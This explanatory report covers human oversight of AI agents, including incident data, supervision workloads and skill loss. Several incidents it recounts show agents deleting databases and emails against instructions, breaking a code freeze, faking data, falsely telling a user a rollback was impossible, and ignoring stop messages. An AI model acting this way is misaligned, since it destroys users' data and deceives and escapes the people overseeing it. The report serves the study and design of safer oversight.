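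The researchers checked a random 280 of the records they had left out of the collection and found that 23 belonged in it, all of which fit the existing categories. At that rate, their search found roughly three quarters of the relevant incidents and missed about 230.

The researchers define "agent" broadly. In 453 of the incidents (65%), the system had low autonomy, meaning a person took part in each of its actions. A typical case is a chatbot giving a false answer. In the other 242, autonomy was high, and the agent made decisions and acted on them while people delegated, approved or observed. The agents in this second group are closer to the office agents that companies now buy. Two of the researchers separately classified 139 incidents and agreed closely, especially about autonomy.

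They found twelve kinds of failure. An incident can count under more than one.

| Kind of failure | Incidents (of 695) | With high autonomy | What it can look like when the agent works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear role | 88 | 25 | Customers take the agent's invented policy for an official statement |
| Unclear provenance | 224 | 40 | Nobody can trace where part of the finished product came from |
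| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | Steps run in the background, out of the user's sight |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 36 | The agent ignores a limit that the user set beforehand |
| Boundary violation | 261 | 91 | The agent buys something when the user asked it only to look |
| Undetected failure | 152 | 38 | An early error feeds into later steps |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 54 | The action is over before anyone can react |
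| Failed intervention or handoff | 42 | 17 | The agent continues after someone tries to stop it |
| No effective repair | 42 | 20 | The action destroys what a reversal would need |
| Behavioural drift | 56 | 13 | Over weeks, the agent departs from its goal |
| Overextended authority | 44 | 28 | Access granted for one job remains available for others |
| Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 5 | The user stops supervising because nothing has gone wrong yet |

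All twelve kinds occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that autonomy mainly changes the form a failure takes. With low autonomy, the problem is usually a wrong output that somebody can still question, while with high autonomy it is more often a change the agent has already made to a file, an account or another person's affairs.

In 60 of the 695 incidents (8.6%), the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop the action before it took effect, either because there was no checkpoint or because notice came too late. This happened in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others. The gap is partly due to the definitions, since a person who takes part in every step usually has a chance to object. In another 42 incidents (6.0%), somebody tried and failed to stop the system or bring in a person. At an Australian telecommunications company, for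 instance, a bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff were trying to stop it.

These counts can't show how often interventions fail at work. The databases rely on public reports, which favour severe outcomes, consumer products and news in English. Successful interventions are rarely reported, so the 42 failures could come from a hundred attempts or a million. The comparison between levels of autonomy is also rough. High-autonomy incidents come mostly from recent years, so some of the differences may reflect newer products. The high-autonomy category combines agents whose users approve a plan first with agents whose users see only a summary at the end, although these users could stop very different things.

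The collection is more useful for showing why it is hard to intervene in time. One agent deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. Another, which reconciled accounts for a financial services firm, exported 45,000 customer records without anyone's approval, and the firm's log recorded the export only after the data had left. Both companies needed a checkpoint before the action, or an agent that lacked the power to take it, because closer watching would probably not have prevented the harm.

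### Three incidents, step by step

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-language requests. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) reconstructs the events from his posts. On 18 July he complained that the agent had been hiding faults with invented data. He then discovered that it had deleted his database, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

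Lemkin had no chance to intervene because he learned of the deletion only after it was complete. The agent then told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. By the next day he had tried one anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already said that rollbacks cover database changes.

The damage was therefore reversible, but Lemkin thought otherwise because he believed the agent's claim that it was not. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. Before a supervisor needs to restore lost data, she should learn how to do it from the documentation.

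Lemkin also found that he could not make the agent respect a freeze on changes. On 20 July he reported that it had broken a new one almost at once. Replit responded by automatically separating the development database from the one customers use, improving rollbacks, and building a planning-only mode. The separation is probably the most valuable change because it protects live data even when the agent ignores an instruction.

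The sequence of events at Amazon is harder to establish because the accounts conflict. According to press reports summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), engineers allegedly let Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025, and it deleted and recreated part of the environment it was working in. The 13-hour outage that followed affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend. The Decoder quotes a senior employee who said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called this outage and another one small but foreseeable.

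Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the interruption was brief and extremely limited, and that no customer asked about it. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action.

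These accounts all leave out when the engineers noticed the problem and whether they tried to stop the agent. Amazon fairly points out that a person with the same access could have made the same mistake, but its explanation also strengthens the case for narrow permissions. If a misconfigured role caused the outage, a correctly configured one would have prevented it, whatever the agent tried to do. Amazon says it has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

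In the third incident, the person noticed in time but could not stop the agent. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and acts on its own initiative. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. In February 2026 she gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to.

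The agent started deleting Yue's emails. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she typed "Do not do that" and "Stop don't do anything" from her phone, without effect. She had to run to the computer and end all the agent's processes there. By then she had lost more than 200 emails, according to Wang and colleagues.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that the large inbox filled the agent's working memory, and that the software then compressed the earlier conversation and lost her instruction. She wasn't certain, because she had also tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive and might have missed one. The evidence is her posts and screenshots.

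At a technology congress in Barcelona, the researcher Kate Crawford said that if someone in Yue's position was having problems, everyone should be asking how to make sure they can delegate to agents in a trusted way (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Yue admitted to overconfidence, but more expertise would not have made her messages work, because a stop message is an instruction that the agent has to read and follow. Ending the agent's processes does not require the agent to do anything.

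Afterwards the agent replied that it had saved a firm rule to show its plan and get approval before acting, but this was another written instruction like the one it had failed to follow. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a prohibition in a prompt against its other instructions, so the prohibition can't guarantee that the agent will comply. An email account that let the agent label messages but not delete them would have set a limit the agent couldn't override.

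### How often people interrupt an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looks at what people do on ordinary days, not just during incidents, using millions of interactions with the company's models. Part of the data comes from Claude Code. The rest is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or sending an email) by agents that customers built on Anthropic's public API.

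Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of their sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, someone who has switched off approval requests may still be supervising actively.

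That is plausible, and it counters the idea that anyone who stops approving actions has stopped paying attention. But the figures could have other explanations. A user who sees a permission prompt can object by refusing it, so some of the extra interruptions may simply replace those refusals. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each action.

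People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with catching mistakes. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

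Most importantly, the study does not measure whether users interrupted when they needed to. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 9 turns out of 100. A user who interrupts 9 turns may have stopped all of those errors or none of them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone, but most of those turns may have been fine.

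Another Anthropic figure shows why such rates are hard to interpret. Among its staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Here the drop probably means the agent got better, but interventions can also fall because supervisors are paying less attention. A company that tracks only how often they step in can't tell which has happened.

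The length of a turn also affects whether anyone is watching and able to interrupt. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, short enough to sit through. But turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long, so they can interrupt only if they happen to look back at the right moment.

The API data cover more kinds of work. About 80% of tool calls appear to come from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appear to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appear irreversible. Claude made these estimates and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the involvement figures as upper limits. Claude found human involvement in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

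Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions, and a deployer's own share may be far higher. One in five of the invoice agent's actions is a payment, so its share is 20%. The API sample also counts individual actions, so agents that take many small steps, such as editing files, count for more.

Anthropic concludes from these findings that regulators should focus on whether people can effectively monitor and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. This standard is sensible, although Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from it. It is also harder to meet than it sounds. Yue appeared to meet it until she tried to stop her agent.

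### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also bring in a person itself. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reasons for stopping were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%);
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%);
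- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%);
- to request missing credentials or access (12%);
- to get approval before acting (11%).

Unlike an interruption, a question from the agent comes before the agent acts and doesn't require the supervisor to be watching. If the invoice agent finds an invoice without a purchase order, it can set the invoice aside, ask about it and continue with the rest.

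The model stops to ask questions more often on complex tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure. Anthropic cautions that the model may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops. The agent also won't ask about errors it doesn't suspect, such as a misread account number, so the payment system should refer a payment to a person whenever the account differs from the one used last time.

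### Making the agent's mistakes reversible

Wang and colleagues argue that a company can't make an agent's action reversible afterwards, because undoing it depends on what the action left intact. One agent, asked to clear a project's temporary files, deleted an entire drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. A company should therefore consider how mistakes could be undone when it decides what the agent may do.

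The simplest method is to have the agent prepare an action without carrying it out. In another of the incidents, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the agent had only been able to report what it found, he would have received a list. The invoice agent can save its emails to suppliers as drafts for a clerk to read and send. Reading them takes time, so drafts make most sense for messages that dispute a bill or commit the company to something.

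A payment delay requires less of the supervisor. The agent schedules the payment, and the money leaves later unless someone objects. The earlier calculation assumed that she stops 95% of the errors she recognises, but that figure depends on when the money leaves. She recognises about half of the agent's four daily errors (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50). Suppose, again with invented figures, that she recognises half of those within an hour of the agent scheduling the payment, 80% within four working hours and 95% within one working day.

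| When the payment leaves | Recognised errors stopped in time | Share of all errors stopped | Errors stopped a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| After 1 hour | 50% | 25% | 1.0 |
| After 4 working hours | 80% | 40% | 1.6 |
| After 1 working day | 95% | 48% | 1.9 |

A setting in the payment system determines whether the same person, equally attentive, stops nearly two errors a day or none. A day's delay does little harm when an invoice is due in thirty days. Some payments are urgent, but a person should approve those exceptions, because fraudulent invoices are often marked urgent too.

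Unlike a draft, a delayed payment goes out unless someone stops it, so the supervisor is on the loop rather than in it. If she is ill on Tuesday, any mistaken payments from Monday still go out on schedule. The company can prevent this by releasing payments only after someone has opened that day's list, but it can't ensure that the person reads it.

Spending limits restrict the damage when nobody notices a fault, but they need careful design. Suppose the agent normally pays £200,000 a day and the company sets a limit of £250,000 to allow for busy days. If a fault makes the agent pay every invoice twice in a row, the limit stops it after £125,000 of duplicates, compared with £200,000 without the limit. Limiting payments to each supplier to the value of its open orders works much better here. If a supplier's open orders come to £3,000, the system refuses a second payment of £3,000.

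Permissions should follow the same logic. The PocketOS agent used a credential issued for managing web domains that also allowed it to delete live data. The invoice agent needs to read invoices and schedule payments to accounts already on the supplier list, but not to edit that list, delete entries or change its own limits. The bank and the accounting system should enforce these restrictions so they hold even if the agent loses or misreads its instructions.

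Backups protect records if the agent can't reach them. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database. The company should keep every earlier version of the bank details in its supplier list, with the date of each change. If someone discovers on Friday that an account has been wrong since Tuesday, she can restore the right one and list every payment that went to the wrong one. Restoring the details won't return the money, but she will know which banks to call.

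She also needs controls that limit the agent without shutting it down. Wang and colleagues found that products rarely offered any, and that people who regained control usually did so through a second device or an administrator. For the invoice agent, useful controls would let her hold one payment, suspend one supplier, or pause all payments while the agent keeps reading invoices. These controls should act on the payment system directly and work from her phone. A separate control should cut off the agent's access to the bank.

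If an agent is stopped after paying 80 of 200 invoices, someone has to know which 80 before it starts again, or it may pay them twice. That list should come from the bank's records, not from the agent.

Some of an agent's actions affect people in ways the company can't reverse. An agent that was exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore her place. An invoice agent that wrongly told a supplier its contract had ended could do similar harm, because the supplier might promise its stock to someone else before the correction arrived.

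Other work can't be delayed, such as live chat, where a customer won't wait a day for someone to review the answer. The company can instead limit what the agent may promise in a reply, for example to refunds of up to £50, and accept that it will sometimes pay a refund that no clerk would have approved.

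## How much agent work one person can supervise

A delay before payment helps only if the supervisor checks the invoice before the delay ends. A company can double an agent's output by paying for more computing, but the supervisor still has an eight-hour day in which to check the work. Companies that give an agent more work nevertheless tend to assume that the attention available for checking it will also grow.

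### When the agent's output doubles

The invoice agent's supervisor spends 1.5 minutes reviewing each of 200 invoices a day, which takes 300 of her 480 working minutes. If the agent starts handling 400 invoices a day, the same review takes 600 minutes. She must then either cut each review to at most 72 seconds and do nothing else all day, or let a queue form.

If she keeps to 1.5 minutes per invoice, she finishes 320 a day and leaves 80 unreviewed. After five days, 400 invoices are waiting, and a new one waits more than a working day, so a payment delay of one working day runs out before she opens it. The company then has to pay without a review or pay its suppliers late.

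If she hurries instead, she misses more errors. The agent now makes eight errors a day. If she still caught 48% of them, she would miss about four, twice as many as before. If hurrying cut her catch rate to 36% (an invented figure), she would miss about five.

Queues also form when the work fits into the day on average. When items arrive at random and review times vary randomly, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait as

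wait = review time × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of her time that reviews take up. At 300 minutes out of 480, u is 62.5% and the average wait is 2.5 minutes. At 95% it is 28.5 minutes. An invoice can easily wait half an hour, but a customer in a live chat can't. A company that fills its supervisor's day completely should therefore expect long waits even if its arithmetic is right.

### The fan-out formula

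Researchers who study robots have long asked how many of them one person can control. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military robot swarms, credits Olsen and Goodrich (2003) with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long she needs to deal with it.

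Suppose a research agent works unattended for 40 minutes and then needs 8 minutes of its supervisor's attention. The fan-out is (40 + 8) / 8 = 6 agents. After she deals with one agent, she spends 8 minutes on each of the other five, which takes 40 minutes, and returns to the first just as it finishes its next stretch of work.

If she also needs 4 minutes to remember what each agent was doing, the fan-out drops to (40 + 12) / 12, or about 4. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drones, similarly adds 5 seconds for regaining awareness to the roughly 33 seconds that pilots needed to take manual control. Someone returning to a half-finished report probably needs much longer than 5 seconds, because she has to reread part of it.

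The formula gives a low limit for short tasks. A typical turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. If the user takes another 45 seconds to read the result and reply, the fan-out is 2.

Longer tasks don't necessarily let one person supervise more agents. An agent that works for 80 minutes instead of 40 may produce twice as much to review. If the review then takes 16 minutes instead of 8, the fan-out is still 6. The supervisor can take on more agents only if her review time grows more slowly than the agents' working time.

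Measured fan-out varies widely. In a search-and-rescue task described in *Plan or not* (2014), it was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found diminishing returns beyond about eight simulated robots and expected that number to depend heavily on the task. An office can't use these figures for its own agents, but it can time those agents and their supervisors.

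### Agents that need attention at the same time

With a fan-out of 6, the supervisor can keep six agents busy only if they finish one after another at regular intervals. In practice, two may finish together, and one has to wait for review. The table uses a standard model of one mechanic looking after several machines to show what happens if working and review times vary randomly around the same averages.

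| Agents | Average wait, 8-minute reviews | Supervisor busy | Average wait, 12-minute reviews | Supervisor busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 min | 32% | 3 min | 44% |
| 4 | 5 min | 60% | 11 min | 76% |
| 6 | 11 min | 81% | 26 min | 93% |
| 8 | 21 min | 93% | 45 min | 99% |

With six agents and 8-minute reviews, finished work waits an average of 11 minutes, even though the supervisor has nothing to review for about a fifth of the day. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person supervising ten laboratory robots would be busy only 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that such averages don't rule out many simultaneous alerts or long waits. It proposes pausing only the robot that needs help and staggering the robots' work, and office agents can also be started at different times.

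Waiting is safe if the agent stops until the supervisor answers, but if the agent carries on, waiting is less safe and the formula is easy to misuse. If an agent picks the wrong exchange rate in its third minute and works for another 37 minutes, its neglect time was only three minutes. But the supervisor sees 40 minutes of smooth progress and may conclude that she can supervise more agents.

The calculation also assumes that a supervisor can handle the full fan-out all day without tiring. In *From One to Many* (2024), people working with a robot swarm found the task harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions. These were reports of how difficult the task felt, so they don't show how many more mistakes people made.

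The time a person spends on an agent also doesn't fully measure mental load. *Plan or not* used the share of a person's time spent on the robot as an indicator of mental load. That share is the inverse of the fan-out, or about 43% for the planning robot and 60% for the other. By this measure, spending eight minutes renaming files is as demanding as spending eight minutes deciding whether a contract exposes the company to a lawsuit.

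### What happened to review when output doubled

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company through this kind of growth. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, which colleagues usually review before accepting. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

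The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He et al. attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied each user's output by 1.46, but this figure is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt it.

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with. The type of review changed as well:

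| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |

People did more work even though these shares fell. For every 100 pull requests the company handled at first, it later handled about 310. People reviewed 89 of the first 100 and commented on 39, and they reviewed about 211 of the later 310 and commented on 65. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on around three a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

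Approving a change without comment can be a sound decision, since many changes have nothing wrong with them. The company's defenders could also argue that it had only stopped asking people to review changes that didn't need it, since developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. He and colleagues accept that quality did not drop suddenly, but they caution that reversals miss many defects, including code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The defence would also be weaker for accounting work, where mistakes are harder to reverse.

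The company had measured its progress by the number of accepted changes, which showed the extra output but not the loss of human review. A finance department that measures its progress by the number of invoices paid would have the same problem.

Each review may also take longer when AI did the work. At this company, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, after adjusting for size, though they needed no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds. A supervisor who takes 1.5 minutes to review a colleague's invoice entry may therefore need longer to review an agent's.

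*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and that share stayed steady. For changes with signs of AI use, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", a group with especially low review rates, the share fell below 30%. But it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so these contributors already received less review than others.

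The changes that seem to need review most don't always get the most scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people worked with AI, changes from developers with little responsibility for the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members. Most changes people made with AI ended without any explicit review.

### More work started than finished

If people have to check, test and approve what agents produce, a large increase in agents' output should lead to a smaller increase in finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this pattern in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Successive generations of AI tools increased the number of saved code changes by a cumulative 40%, 140% and 180%. Releases rose by only 30% according to MIT Sloan, or 20% according to LeadDev.

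Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean that it can't. A textbook model with that elasticity is

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is AI effort and H is human effort. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration. If both start at 1 and AI effort rises by 180%, output rises by 24%. With unlimited AI effort and the same people, it rises by only 26%.

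Review is one possible reason for the gap, but someone also has to decide what to build, test it and find users for it. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four major marketplaces but no increase in total use, which suggests that faster review alone would not have turned all the extra code into useful software. An accounts department should expect the slowest human step to determine how much an agent saves, and review is a likely candidate.

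### Time spent managing agents

Anthropic has studied the same problem among its own staff, including people who don't write software. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents that employees used interactively were working six hours for each hour an employee worked. It describes human attention as the bottleneck for agents' output. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produce, and checking takes longer than reading. They probably leave much of it unread.

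Employees have responded by doing more "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (Business Today) places the rise between autumn 2025 and spring 2026 and also counts setting up and directing AI systems as meta-work.

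The 22% is a share of sessions, not of employees' working time, and it combines checking with setup and toolmaking. Still, it suggests that a company should count this work when it estimates what an agent saves. If the invoice supervisor spends an hour a day updating the agent's instructions, she has 420 minutes left and can review at most 280 invoices, down from 320.

In an internal survey in April 2026, 20% of the employees who responded said their work had shifted from doing tasks to managing agents, according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026). One engineer compared supervising several agents to looking after several children who all want the same amount of attention.

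Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents spent 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, objects that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This objection is important because an agent waiting for an answer costs little and does no damage. If managers treat its idle time as waste, they will be tempted to start more agents or remove the checkpoints, and either would leave the supervisor with less control.

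The study also found that between December 2025 and May 2026, invoices processed per accounts-payable employee rose to 1.4 times the earlier level and contracts per legal employee rose to 3.1 times, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. In the invoice example, 1.4 times the work is 280 invoices and 420 minutes of review, which still fits into a day. A lawyer who handles 3.1 times as many contracts can't give each the same attention as before, unless reading contracts used to take less than a third of her time. The figures count output at a company that sells the agents, and they don't show whether anyone missed more errors.

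### Matching the work to the supervisor's time

A company with more agent work than its supervisor can review has several options. The table compares these options for a workload of 400 invoices a day, eight of them wrong. An ordinary review takes 1.5 minutes per invoice and stops 48% of errors, while a careful one takes 4 minutes and stops 90%. All the figures are illustrative.

| Remedy | Review time a day | Errors stopped | What the company gives up |
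|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry through all 400 | 480 min | 2.9 of 8 | Care with each invoice |
| Review 100 at random | 150 min | 1.0 of 8 | Any chance of stopping errors in the other 300 |
| Carefully review the 100 riskiest | 400 min | 4.5 of 8 | Protection when a bad invoice looks routine |
| Limit the agent to 320 | 480 min | 3.1 of 6.4 | Speed, as 80 invoices wait or go to a clerk |
| Add a second reviewer | 600 min | 3.8 of 8 | Part of the labour saving |
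| Carefully review what another agent flags | 98 min | 4.3 of 8 | A person's view of everything it doesn't flag |

If the agent misreads a tax rule and gets 5% of invoices wrong, a supervisor who checks a random sample of 100 will catch at least one error about 91% of the time, even if she recognises only 48% of the errors she sees. A single fraudulent invoice has a 25% chance of being in the same sample and about a 12% chance of being caught. Sampling therefore suits work in which each error does little harm and the main danger is that the agent repeats it.

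Reviewing by risk does well in the table because the riskiest 100 invoices are assumed to contain five of the eight errors. If they contain only two, their proportional share, careful review stops 1.8 errors, and the company would stop more by giving as many invoices as possible an ordinary review. A company can check how well it judges risk by also reviewing some invoices it considers safe. In programming, AI already does some of this sorting. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 25% of surveyed developers used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention.

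Limiting an agent's output is less popular with people who bought it for its speed, but it lets a manager see when the supervisor has fallen behind, because unprocessed invoices pile up. Without a limit, the backlog may instead become payments that nobody has properly checked. The limit works best as a cap on the review queue. For example, the agent might stop taking new invoices once 100 are waiting for review, then start again when the supervisor has caught up.

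Hiring another reviewer is the simplest answer and often a good one. Two people could review all 400 invoices in 300 minutes each, or 600 minutes in total. Processing the invoices by hand at 6 minutes each would take 2,400 minutes, or five working days. But the company has to be willing to hire, and people at the 58 companies in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) described few layoffs but reduced hiring. A second reviewer also shortens the queue without making either person better at recognising errors.

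Using agents to review agents takes the least human time in the example. The table assumes that the reviewing agent flags 60% of the wrong invoices and 5% of the correct ones, so the supervisor examines about 24. If the reviewing agent shares most of the first agent's misunderstandings and flags only 20% of the wrong invoices, she stops 1.4 errors a day instead of 4.3. Her list would be almost as long, so she couldn't tell from the list alone that more errors were getting through.

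Automated reviewers also create some work. In the *Level Up!* survey, 89% of developers checked whether AI comments on the changes they were reviewing were valid. The study found no evidence that AI review solves the problem of having too much to review. Its interviews suggest that developers turned to AI review because they were already overloaded, so the link between AI review and overload doesn't show that the tools added to it.

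These remedies work better together. The supervisor could spend 98 minutes on the flagged invoices and 150 on a random sample of the others to see what the reviewing agent misses. She would still have almost four hours, and could use some of that time to examine every change of bank details herself. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which work may go ahead without human review, and track what people no longer review. For the invoice agent, that could mean reporting the number of payments no person has checked beside the number of invoices paid.

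## Keeping supervisors skilled enough to judge the work

However a company divides the review, it needs a supervisor who can tell whether an invoice is correct. She probably learned this by processing invoices herself, which is now the agent's job. A company that makes its best clerk the supervisor assumes that her expertise will last without practice and that someone else will have it when she leaves.

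### Bainbridge's argument

A psychologist at University College London explained more than forty years ago why such expertise tends to disappear. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where computers had taken over much of the control from human operators. Her argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which mostly means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
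2. Operators take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than they did for ordinary running.
3. Skills fade without use. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching may perform like a beginner.
4. New operators never develop the skill, because it comes from controlling the process and seeing whether their decisions work. Classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute.

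Operators get less practice as the machine becomes more reliable. Bainbridge therefore concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, though a manager would probably budget the least for training on those systems.

She also mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Offices that adopt agents now are in the same position. Their supervisors learned the work before the agent arrived, so the first few years could go well without being much evidence of how the next generation of supervisors will manage.

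Not all of this applies to offices. An operator who takes over an industrial process may have only minutes to steady it, whereas an accountant who finds a fault can usually stop the agent, look up the rule and ask a colleague. Bainbridge considers automatic shutdown the straightforward solution where stopping is simple and cheap. But an office supervisor still needs to know every day what a correct result looks like.

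### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who rely on agents get less practice at weighing evidence, lose track of what the system is doing and approve its work more carelessly. If developers then train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that people check even less carefully.

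The paper reviews existing work and makes an argument, but it reports no new measurements. It cites research that measured brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model and found reduced connectivity, which Mitchell and colleagues call initial evidence. It also cites developers' own accounts of losing touch with the code they review. In other studies it cites, people mistook fluent writing or citations for accuracy, but people can make that mistake the first time they use a chatbot.

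The rest is inference, since Mitchell and colleagues don't describe any study that tested people before and after months of supervising agents, and they present the training feedback loop only as a possibility.

Their slogan may also be wrong about why supervisors lose skill. A clerk who stops processing invoices will get out of practice whether she supervises an agent or moves to the sales department. Supervision may even slow the decline, since reading 200 invoices a day gives her some practice. If supervisors lose skill mainly because they no longer do the work, a company can reduce the loss without giving up supervision.

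Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that it will fail.

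### Whether experts lose their skills

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. They used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, but the share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

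Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool.

| Examinations that found a growth | Before the tool | With the tool | Without it, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
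| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures are for adenomas and the Norwegian ones are for polyps of at least 5 mm, so only the changes can be compared between the two countries. The last two columns for Poland cover the same months.

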